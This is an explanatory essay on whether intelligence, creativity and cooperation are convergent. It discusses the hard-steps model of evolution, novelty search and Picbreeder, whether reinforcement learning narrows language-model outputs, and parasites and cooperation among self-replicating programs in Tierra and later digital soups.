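In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that our late arrival on Earth suggests that intelligence is rare. On the estimates that Shulman and Bostrom use, Earth will support life for about 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable, the few planets where it evolves will tend to produce it late. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) considers this timing only weak evidence for rarity, but suggests that the conclusion holds for both broad and narrow definitions of intelligence.

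Carter proposed that evolution had to pass one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take a large part of a planet's habitable lifetime or longer. The economist Robin Hanson compared such steps to locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only about successful attempts, even a lock that normally takes a million years will seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour. We therefore can't tell how hard the hardest locks are, but we can roughly estimate how many there were from the time left at the end.

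The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in a time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among planets where intelligence eventually evolves, the share that have it as early as Earth did is therefore

$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^n = 0.8^n$$

The probability is 80% with one hard step, 21% with seven and about 1% with twenty. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and at most one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six million years ago. This limits only the number of steps, so a single step could still be extremely unlikely.

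In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether any hard steps are needed to explain the timing. Carter could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but they argue that Earth was uninhabitable for people during most of its history. The highest permanent settlements suggest that humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also could not appear until oxygen rose, although they needed much less of it.

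The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The main reason for thinking them improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations for this. A step may have happened several times, but all but one of the resulting lineages died out without a recognisable trace. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae captured photosynthetic bacteria, and the ancestors of some amoebae did so separately. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, and the amoeba lineage, which has only three known photosynthetic species, could easily have vanished. Alternatively, the first lineage to take a step may have used up the opportunity, or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could repeat it.

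The case for a hard final step to humans is also uncertain. Mills and colleagues point out that tool use, creativity, social behaviour and learning passed between generations exist in other animals, though nobody has observed them combined in a technological civilisation outside the human line. The origin of life may also have been easier than Carter supposed. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) finds odds of at least 8.7 to 1 that life tends to start quickly, even allowing for the possibility that life must start early for observers to have time to evolve. These odds assume that chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago came from living things.

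Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model. Their oxygen argument explains why people could not have appeared much earlier, but it doesn't show that people, or anything like them, were likely to appear once there was enough oxygen. They also accept that the rise of oxygen might have been improbable. Telescope observations may eventually help to settle the question. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, astronomers should find many planets with simpler life and very few with oxygen.

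## Creativity and search without a fixed goal

In Avida, programs evolved the hardest logic operation only when simpler operations also earned rewards, and the experimenters chose those rewards. People who want something new usually don't know which intermediate results will lead to it. Some researchers conclude that such a search can work better without a goal. Others think that optimising directly for a goal is enough.

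Creativity here means producing solutions that are new and useful, which excludes a random string of letters or a copy of a good bridge. A process can be creative in this sense without enjoying novelty, as natural selection was when it produced wings.

### Rewarding difference

An evolutionary algorithm normally breeds from the candidates that score best on a task. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe an alternative called novelty search, which breeds from the candidates whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already produced. Novelty search resembles a curiosity bonus, except that it uses novelty to select which candidates reproduce rather than to shape what a single agent learns.

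Their main test used simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, using its distance from the walls in six directions and the rough direction of the goal. The search lets a robot run for a fixed time and records where it ends up. It compares this end point with those of the other robots in the population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. The robot's novelty is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

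$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's end point, $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest other end point, and the distance is squared. If $k$ is 2, a robot that stops 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores $(1+4)/2=2.5$, while one that stops 10 and 12 units away scores $(100+144)/2=122$. The search breeds from the second robot, and the offspring have slightly altered networks, sometimes with extra neurons or connections. If the second robot's score is above a threshold, the search also adds the robot to the archive, so later robots score less for stopping in the same place. The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to determine when to end the search.

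As in Go-Explore, the preference for new places belongs to the program that runs the search, not to the robots.

### Dead ends near the goal

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two versions of the same algorithm, one that selected robots for finishing close to the goal and one that selected them at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Selection for closeness to the goal | Random selection |
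|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

(A later passage in the paper gives four successes instead of three for closeness to the goal on the hard maze.)

The hard maze has dead ends that are close to the goal but separated from it by a wall. The real route first leads away from the goal, so robots that start along it score worse than robots stuck in a dead end, and selection eliminates them. Researchers call such a problem deceptive, because improving the score leads away from the solution. Novelty search doesn't get stuck this way, because a dead end stops being novel once a few robots have finished there.

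In the hard maze, selecting for closeness worked no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze it always succeeded, but tested about 56,000 robots on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested novelty search again on these mazes and on more difficult ones. With the best settings, novelty search found 48 solutions to the original hard maze and 24 to the most difficult new one.

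Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so these results can't show how common deception is elsewhere. They argue that deception becomes more likely as goals become more ambitious. A second experiment gives this some support, because simulated two-legged robots walked significantly further when novelty search had evolved their controllers than when selection had favoured walking. Rewarding the robot that falls furthest forward can favour a lunge that never develops into a walk. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, and once the easy ways have been tried, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do something new.

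### Too many ways to be different

Novelty search did badly once the researchers removed two outer walls of the maze. A robot could then earn a high score by ending up at a slightly different spot outside, which did not improve the population's ability to navigate mazes. Selecting for the goal did no better, so a failure of novelty search does not mean that a goal would have worked.

The size of the space was only part of the problem. In another experiment in the closed maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of by its end point. This greatly increased the number of possible behaviours but hardly changed the success rate. They suggest this is because the networks start small and grow. Chaotic paths usually require a complicated network, so the search tries simpler, more regular behaviour first. Outside the maze, however, even simple behaviour could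 keep producing new end points. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) says that novelty search can perform poorly when the range of behaviours is vast or includes differences irrelevant to the task.

Users of novelty search also have to decide which differences in behaviour count. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the method therefore depends on its users' beliefs, and the maze results support this. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, instead of by its end point, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39. Distance alone hides many useful differences, because it treats robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical if they are equally far from it. The end point works well partly because the experimenters know that the solution to a maze is a place. Users can therefore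 put knowledge of the goal into the description of behaviour, even though the search itself ignores the goal.

One response is to reward task performance as well as novelty. *AI-GAs* (2019) reports that this combination often works but still tends to produce variations on a single theme. It also says novelty alone is unlikely to reproduce the explosion of complexity on Earth.

Quality-diversity methods keep good solutions of many different kinds. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the user chooses features, such as a walking robot's height and weight, that divide possible designs into cells. The algorithm keeps the best walker it has found in each cell. It repeatedly picks one of these, alters a copy and tests it. It keeps the copy if the cell for the copy's height and weight is empty or holds a worse walker.

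A tall, heavy robot therefore doesn't have to outwalk a small, light one to survive. Its altered descendants may fall into another cell and be the best there, so a mediocre design can still lead to a good one. The limited number of cells also prevents endless trivial variations from counting as new. These methods reduce the problem of large spaces, but they still depend on human judgement because people choose the cells and the test.

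Another way to use human judgement is to ask people during the search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) combined novelty search with a person's choices.

### Breeding pictures

The best-known search guided by human choices is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and saw their altered offspring. Visitors could publish an image they liked, and others could continue breeding from it. Users had published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations by the time Secretan, Beato and colleagues described the site in *Picbreeder* (2011).

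A small neural network draws each image. For each point, it takes the point's position and distance from the centre and calculates how the point should look. As with the maze robots, the networks start simple and gain neurons and connections over the generations.

One line of images passed through shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and after 74 generations produced a convincing skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same algorithm could find such images when they were set as targets. They replaced the human visitors with a program that selected the images most like the target, and ran the algorithm 20 times for each of six targets, with a population of 150 images and up to 30,000 generations per run.

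| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs with a target | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | none |

Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make this deception worse, because the early ancestors of the eye image looked nothing like an eye and the program would reject them even more firmly.

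However, this comparison makes Picbreeder's search look more efficient than it was. Nobody on the site set out to breed a skull. Woolley and Stanley chose it afterwards from thousands of published images, so its 74 generations leave out the lines that led nowhere interesting. At 15 images per generation, the site's 140,000 generations produced at least 2.1 million images. A single run aimed at the skull could examine 4.5 million, so the difference in effort is much smaller than 74 against 30,000 suggests. Twenty such runs still failed, but Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch.

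They argue that Picbreeder's real achievement was to keep producing interesting images, rather than any particular one. That is a reasonable standard for creativity, but a search that meets it may never produce a specific thing that someone needs, such as a bridge or a vaccine. Picbreeder had no single goal, but at each step a person kept the images that looked better by some standard, so it was still optimisation, with standards that changed from one visitor to the next. Because the results depended so much on human taste, Picbreeder can't show whether a search without people would find anything that people consider interesting.

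### Two networks that draw the same skull

Searching without a fixed target may also affect how easily later searches can build on the result. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared the skull network from Picbreeder with one trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture. They first rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to match the colour of every point, and its finished skull looked the same as the evolved one.

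The networks were very different internally. The researchers drew each neuron's response across the whole picture as an image to see how each network built up its skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, hardly any symmetry was visible until the final output.

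Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. Changing a weight in the trained network usually distorted the picture in meaningless ways. The researchers say the evolved network comes close to a "unified factored representation", which stores each regularity once and can vary features independently. They call the opposite a "fractured entangled representation" and compare it to spaghetti code. According to *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), the same researchers found a similar contrast between two networks that drew a butterfly.

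If these results extend to large models, a model could perform very well on existing problems and still be bad at creating new things. Someone who has memorised a single face but doesn't understand that faces are symmetrical will struggle to invent another. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3, an early language model, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder might remain. That is possible, but results from the drawing networks can't establish that it happens. They also say that gradient descent need not always produce this disorder, particularly if researchers use it to pursue novelty instead of a fixed target.

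The evolved network grew from a tiny one, people chose its ancestors, and it had no fixed target, so any of these differences might explain why it is so orderly. Woolley and Stanley's experiment partly separates them by keeping the growing networks but replacing the people with a target. When it did reproduce the crescent, the new networks had about 26 connections on average, compared with seven in the original. This suggests that pursuing a target can produce bloated networks even if they start small, though the number of connections doesn't show how well they are organised.

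Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that a network's layout also matters. When they kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its adjustable weights and trained it by gradient descent, some of the orderly features returned. They also developed a way to remove neurons that duplicate others. Training the remaining network made it more orderly, but three standard methods of removing connections did not, even when they left the same number of connections. The best number of layers differed for each picture. A fixed target therefore doesn't rule out an orderly network, but gradient descent found one only under narrow conditions and never fully matched the originals.

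Some evidence suggests that order helps with later learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) considers networks that draw a V-shaped graph. If a network stores the slope once for both sides, training it on the right side alone can make the left side steeper too. If it stores the sides separately, the same training may spoil the left. In this experiment and in one with pictures, the orderly networks forgot much less of what they had already learned. The advantage depended on small changes that fitted the existing pattern, and larger ones could break it. The orderly networks were either built by hand or came from Picbreeder, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces such order.

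### Discoveries made with a fixed goal

Systems that aim at a fixed goal can still make creative discoveries. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is an example. It needs a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. A language model suggests changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and the system stores promising versions for the model to develop further. One of its results was a procedure for multiplying certain small matrices with fewer multiplications than Volker Strassen's well-known method.

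AlphaEvolve found this new and useful result by optimising a score. But it keeps some lower-scoring programs, using a method based partly on MAP-Elites, so that different approaches survive. ShinkaEvolve, a later system of the same kind from Sakana AI, also rejects suggested programs that are too similar to ones it already has. These systems show that a search with a fixed goal can be creative, but not that it can do without variety. Their language models were also trained on a great deal of human code and mathematics, which gives them many intermediate ideas that the maze robots had to discover from scratch.

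Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of originality because there is no published solution to copy. Epoch AI, a research organisation, set models 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved only two, but most mathematicians would solve none. A valid proof is new and useful however the model found it. OpenAI published further mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, each of which counts as a solution only once a mathematician or a proof-checking program has confirmed it.

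Mathematics may suit direct optimisation better than mazes do. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, so a reward based on its output does not favour a wrong approach that looks nearly right. But the reward gives no guidance to a model that never produces a correct proof. Such a model needs many varied attempts, so it matters whether training reduces that variety.

### Whether training narrows the answers

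Language models first learn to predict human text, which produces a base model. Many are then trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), found that this second stage often reduces the range of problems a model can solve, while making it more reliable.

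Both can happen because reliability and range are different measures. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt will solve it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Training can raise a model's average success rate while eliminating rare answers that work. In a hypothetical example, a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 17.5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only the first.

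Yue and colleagues also report that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning the trained models used. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's output could introduce new ways of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning could still produce something new in practice. A base model might have one chance in a trillion of writing a certain proof, so nobody would ever see it. Training that raised the chance to one in ten would make the proof available for the first time. The finding is most worrying for rare answers that someone could still have found by asking the base model repeatedly.

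*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this limit, arguing that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. A curriculum generally leads a learner through tasks in a planned order, so it can reward intermediate steps, as Avida did. Lehman and Stanley objected in their work on mazes that someone must already know which steps to reward, which may be impossible for ambitious goals. A curriculum may therefore extend what training can achieve without providing a way to find steps that nobody has thought of.

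Language models may give similar responses even on open-ended tasks, where there is no correct answer for training to favour. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 language models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They considered such sameness a long-term threat to human creativity.

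Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%. Other comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets and many rarer images. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. These results correct the original description of two clusters, but they don't suggest much variety, since one image dominates even more than that description implied. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

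Their more serious objection is to the measurement. Jiang and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. They compared the results with answers to unrelated prompts, whose typical similarity was about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a subject and often a format, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of such pairs also exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

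Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers, because neither collected human answers to the same prompts. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and models could have learned to use it often from human writing, before any further training. Researchers would have to compare the same models before and after each stage of training to find out whether optimisation reduced the variety.

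Jiang and colleagues found that one method of sampling less predictable words did little to make answers more varied, and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Trained models can therefore still produce at least some of the missing variety, although a greater range of metaphors doesn't guarantee better ones.

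## Self-replicating programs, their parasites and their mergers

Cooperation, unlike curiosity or creativity, takes at least two parties. The simplest that researchers have studied are computer programs that do little except copy themselves. If these programs come to cooperate even though nobody rewards them for it, that would be some evidence that cooperation is a convergent trait.

### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

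The biologist Thomas Ray built a digital world called Tierra partly because biology has only one example of life to study. All life on Earth presumably shares a common ancestor, so biologists can't tell which of its features are general and which are peculiar to this planet, as Ray argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Life that evolved separately in a computer would provide a comparison.

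Tierra is a block of computer memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Programs compete for that space and for processing time. Each program can write only to its own stretch of memory and to a second stretch it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and run any code nearby. Once the memory is about 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. Random mistakes in copying and running the code provide variation.

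Ray wrote the first program by hand. It has 80 instructions, and all it does is copy itself. It finds its beginning and end, works out its length, reserves that much memory, copies its code there one instruction at a time and sets the copy running. To find a part of its code, it searches for a short marker pattern.

These markers made it easy for parasites to evolve. In one case that Ray describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a single-bit mutation turned the marker for the copying code into the marker for the program's end. The mutant therefore calculated its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring that lacked the copying code. Such a program can't reproduce alone, but if a complete program lies within a few hundred instructions, the search for the missing marker finds the neighbour's copying code, and the parasite runs that instead. The parasite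 doesn't harm its host directly, but it competes better for the memory they share.

In the arms race that followed, some programs with 79 instructions resisted the parasites, which soon died out around them. Later, a parasite with 51 instructions could live alongside the resistant programs, although fourteen others of the same length could not. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, evolved to exploit the parasites and drove them to extinction by taking over their processing time. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code loaded the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's location and size instead of returning control, so the processor copied the hyper-parasite from then on.

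The remaining programs were very similar to each other, and some of their descendants, with 61 instructions, could copy themselves only in groups. To reach its own beginning, such a program has to jump to a marker at the end of a similar program just before it in memory, from which execution runs on into the first program. Without that neighbour, the copying fails. Ray thinks selection favoured this arrangement because it allowed the programs to be 24% shorter than the ancestor. Eventually cheats with only 27 instructions invaded the groups by sitting between two members and capturing the execution as it passed from one to the other.

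Cooperation evolved in Tierra without a reward for it, but parasitism evolved first and in more than one form. The cooperation depended on having nearly identical neighbours, and cheaters could exploit it. Ray's account describes particular programs, so it can't show how often cooperative groups would evolve across many repeats of the experiment.

### A soup that starts as noise

Tierra and its successor Avida each began with a working replicator, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random bytes. Its soup contains $2^{17}$, or 131,072, strings of 64 bytes, called tapes. Ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions in a minimal programming language called BFF. The instructions move two heads along the tape, add or subtract one from a byte, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of code. The value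 zero ends a loop, and all other values are data.

In each round, or epoch, the system pairs tapes at random and joins each pair end to end. It runs the resulting 128 bytes as one program, reading at most 8,192 characters before it stops, then cuts the string in half and puts both halves back. Since instructions and data share the same tape, the program can overwrite any part of itself or its partner. The system also changes a few bytes at random. It never scores tapes or selects which ones survive.

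A replicator is a tape $S$ that turns whatever tape $F$ comes after it into another $S$:

$$S+F\;\longrightarrow\;S+S$$

The researchers analysed one self-replicating program, a loop that copied its code into its partner one byte at a time. It wrote the copy backwards, but the code was a palindrome, so the copy was identical to the original.

To detect a takeover, the researchers compressed the soup, because a soup full of copies shrinks far more than random bytes do. Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. They were rarely there at the start, since only three of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs, compared with 22% of runs when the researchers added a hand-written replicator to the random tapes. Random mutation was also unnecessary, since replicators took over in about half the runs with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings. Agüera y Arcas and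 colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allows a replicator only one byte long, replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none arose in billions of executions. A replicator spread quickly in SUBLEQ when the researchers put one in, but the shortest that they could write was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allowed one of 25 bytes, and still none arose. If every byte had to be exactly right, a random string of 25 bytes would match that program about once in $10^{60}$ attempts. The researchers suspect that length matters a great deal but is not the only factor. Replication is therefore convergent across several quite different languages, but only where chance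 or simple interactions can produce a first replicator.

### The claim that mergers drive complexity

In his book *What is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas argues more broadly that life becomes more complex largely through symbiogenesis, the merger of existing organisms into a new kind. The best-known example is the mitochondrion, which supplies complex cells with energy and descends from a free-living bacterium. He sees something similar in the soup, where scraps of code that help to copy each other combine into larger replicators. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) cites the book for further evidence from the human genome, which contains more DNA from retroviruses that inserted themselves than DNA that codes for proteins.

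If every large step in complexity required separate parties to join forces, any complex mind would be a product of cooperation, whatever its ancestry. That would be a strong argument for the universalist view.

A year later, Agüera y Arcas and some of his colleagues tested part of the claim in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether joining programs in pairs is an especially good way to find a replicator. The earlier experiments could detect a replicator only after it had taken over, so the team first built a direct test. The test joins a program to random noise, takes the half that should now hold a copy, joins that to fresh noise, and continues for five generations. It runs several such chains in parallel and counts the program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes come out consistently.

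The team then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first replicator.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| The soup, with programs joined in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, as frequent as those the soup writes just before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, with an even chance that each is an instruction | 450,000 |
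| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup beat uniform sampling by a factor of about six, but a simple change to the sampling beat the soup by a factor of 11. Starting a head at position 64, as in the last row, is a small hint that helps a lot, because the two heads then begin at matching places in the two tapes and a program doesn't have to line them up before copying. Even uniform sampling needed less than twice as many attempts as it would take, on average, to hit three particular bytes by chance, so replicators in this language are fairly easy to find, whatever the method. Most of these runs used a dialect of BFF that moves one of the heads automatically, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024.

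The comparison may have been unfair to the soup, because somebody had to know which bytes were instructions and make them more common in the better samplers. Sampling a new tape also changes many more bytes than an interaction in the soup does. To address the second point, Knierim and colleagues changed only 1% to 2% of the bytes at each step, as interactions in the soup did. At those rates, random changes with an even chance of an instruction needed between 2.1 and 4.1 million programs, which is still fewer than the soup needed. Uniform changes needed between 200 and 440 million. Interaction is therefore much better than uniform mutation, but no better than mutation biased towards instructions.

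They also tested whether replicators have to build up through mergers. They defined a merger as the copying of two or more neighbouring bytes that had never been copied together before, and traced how later mergers built on earlier ones. They cancelled any interaction whose merger built on too many earlier layers or drew on too many separate sources. Even strict limits only somewhat slowed the appearance of replicators. When the team banned copying altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40% of runs still produced a replicator within 50 million epochs.

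The limits did stop replicators from taking over the soup. This is weaker evidence for mergers than it may seem, because a replicator spreads by copying, and a rule that cancels some copying can stop it from spreading whether or not mergers had improved it.

BFF therefore supports less of the wider claim than before. The soup still shows that replication can begin without a designer or a score, and that a replicator can spread only if programs interact. It no longer shows that replicators arise because smaller parts cooperate. Knierim and colleagues still believe that biology makes powerful use of recombination, including the transfer of genes between separate organisms. But they no longer consider BFF an effective model of recombination, and say that finding a good one remains an open problem. The evidence that mitochondria came from a merger is biological, so it doesn't depend on the soup.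 It establishes that mergers have mattered greatly in the history of life on Earth, but not that complexity generally requires them.

### Replicators with a task

Copying oneself is a very limited achievement, so another team at Google also gave replicators calculations to do. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, an old microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 grids, or niches, and gave each niche a different polynomial to calculate. The task is harder on the Z80 because it has no instruction for multiplication.

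In each epoch, the system runs a program on three inputs. If all three answers are right, the program interacts with another one with probability

$$1-0.3\,\frac{k}{512}$$

where $k$ is the average number of steps it took, up to 512. A program that gets an answer wrong interacts with probability 0.3. Even the slowest correct program therefore interacts more than twice as often as one that fails. An interaction joins two programs, runs them and splits them, as in BFF, and a correct answer does nothing to copy the program that gave it. A program has to carry its own copying code in the same 32 bytes as its code for the task.

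The first replicators to spread needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves. They displaced programs that could do the calculation tasks, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a second kind took over that used a built-in instruction for copying a whole block of memory. It needed only a few bytes to copy itself, which left the rest of the program free for other code, and the number of solved tasks rose. These compact replicators also took over when there were no tasks, because they survived mutations better, but the tasks sped up their takeover.

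Cicala and colleagues then removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives. A different compact replicator evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop. It consistently replaced the longer kind in runs with tasks, but in runs without tasks the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs. Compact copying therefore looks convergent under this pressure, though the instructions used depend on which ones are available.

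One interaction in twenty paired a program with a partner chosen from the whole population instead of just its own niche. Without these links, no niche solved anything harder than a linear polynomial. Giving one task the entire population of 524,288 programs didn't help much, since these isolated populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Rewarding nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Too much mixing also hurt, as programs did worse on the harder tasks when half of all partners came from the whole population.

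The links helped because programs that solved an easy polynomial could spread to a niche with a harder one and evolve further there. This is another way to avoid the deception that trapped the maze robots, and nobody had to choose the intermediate steps. When the researchers moved a whole population from easier tasks to harder ones, it did markedly better on quadratic and cubic polynomials if they followed a route that programs had already taken between the niches.

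This should not be counted as cooperation, because a replicator arriving from another niche normally overwrites its partner, and the niche it came from gets nothing in return. The experiment also gave two programs no way to solve a task together. Cicala and colleagues did not systematically study mergers, and most of the dominant replicators they inspected reproduced without exchanging code. A separate version, in which the system itself copied programs perfectly, solved more of the hard tasks. The benefit came from variety and occasional migration, both of which can exist among complete rivals.

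### When parasites win

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli had found a similar benefit in the 1950s in some of the first experiments on artificial evolution. Each experiment used a row of up to 512 cells, each either empty or holding a whole number. In every generation, a number $n$ can copy itself $n$ cells along the row. If it lands where another number $m$ was, it also makes a copy $m$ cells from its original position. A 4 that lands on a −3, for example, makes one copy four cells to the right and another three cells to the left. Numbers can therefore multiply faster alongside other numbers than alone, and groups emerged that reproduced together.

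Parasites also appeared in Barricelli's worlds. These patterns could multiply only beside a host, and the host sometimes died as a result. Worlds with the same collision rule everywhere usually ended up filled with copies of one simple organism. Barricelli kept his worlds changing for longer by using different rules in different regions, or by exchanging segments between parallel worlds, which resembled the linked niches of the Z80 experiment. Ashford and colleagues caution that he lacked the resources to verify rigorously that his organisms had lifelike properties.

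Barricelli thought that copying and mutation could not start evolution without symbiosis. Ashford and colleagues explored one of his later ideas with simulated strands of DNA. Strands that could only grow at one end rarely built up repeated sequences of six to eight letters, while those that could also pair with each other, merge and split often did. But these strands reproduce by pairing and splitting, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of merging from the effect of reproduction.

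Parasites threaten any such group of replicators, because a replicator that uses another's copying machinery doesn't have to carry its own. Koonin (2026) explains in *The first major transition* that when all the replicators mix freely, the parasites copy themselves faster and take over, until too few of the others remain to do the copying and the whole population collapses. Compartments can prevent this. If each group of replicators lives inside its own simple cell, a cell full of parasites dies without killing the others.

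Koonin describes a computer model in which cells that contain replicators compete with empty cells. Some of the replicators are helpers, which carry their own copying machinery and make the cell more likely to reproduce. Others are parasites, which depend on the helpers' machinery and only use up resources. Besides having a wall, the cells with replicators had to meet three conditions to win. The replicators had to copy themselves about once per cell division, because faster copying left the cell without the resources to divide. The cell had to use its resources efficiently enough to support both processes. More surprisingly, it had to share out its replicators at random when it divided.

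Random division helps because it can produce cells without parasites. Suppose a cell has one helper and one parasite, and each makes one copy before the cell divides. If the cell divides them equally, both daughters get one of each, and so do all their descendants. If each replicator instead goes to either daughter at random, there is a one in two chance that both parasites end up in the same daughter, and then a three in four chance that the other daughter gets at least one helper. So three in eight divisions produce a daughter with helpers and no parasites, and its descendants can outcompete the rest. In the model, cells that divided their replicators equally died out because the parasites took over.

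Koonin suggests that the helpers later merged into long chromosomes. Each had carried its own copying machinery, and a merged genome needs only one set. A helper couldn't save resources by dropping its machinery, because it would then depend on the others. Once a cell had only one or two large genomes, dividing them accurately became worthwhile. But accurate division no longer cleared out parasites, so cells needed other defences. Simulations support this hypothesis, but nobody has yet observed these steps in a laboratory.

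The model helps to explain Tierra, whose compartments were only half closed. Programs could not overwrite each other's memory, but they could run their neighbours' code, which let parasites in. The ancestor and its first parasite settled into a stable cycle instead of collapsing, probably because the parasite could copy itself only when a host was within reach and so could not multiply for long once hosts became scarce. The resistant programs then evolved a defence, as Koonin thinks cells eventually had to.

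Parasites appeared in Tierra and among Barricelli's numbers, and Koonin regards them as inevitable wherever replicators evolve. This evidence makes the case for parasitism being convergent at least as strong as the case for cooperation. Cooperation lasts under narrower conditions, such as when barriers keep the harm from cheating close to the cheat.

### Merging, mutual benefit and concern for others

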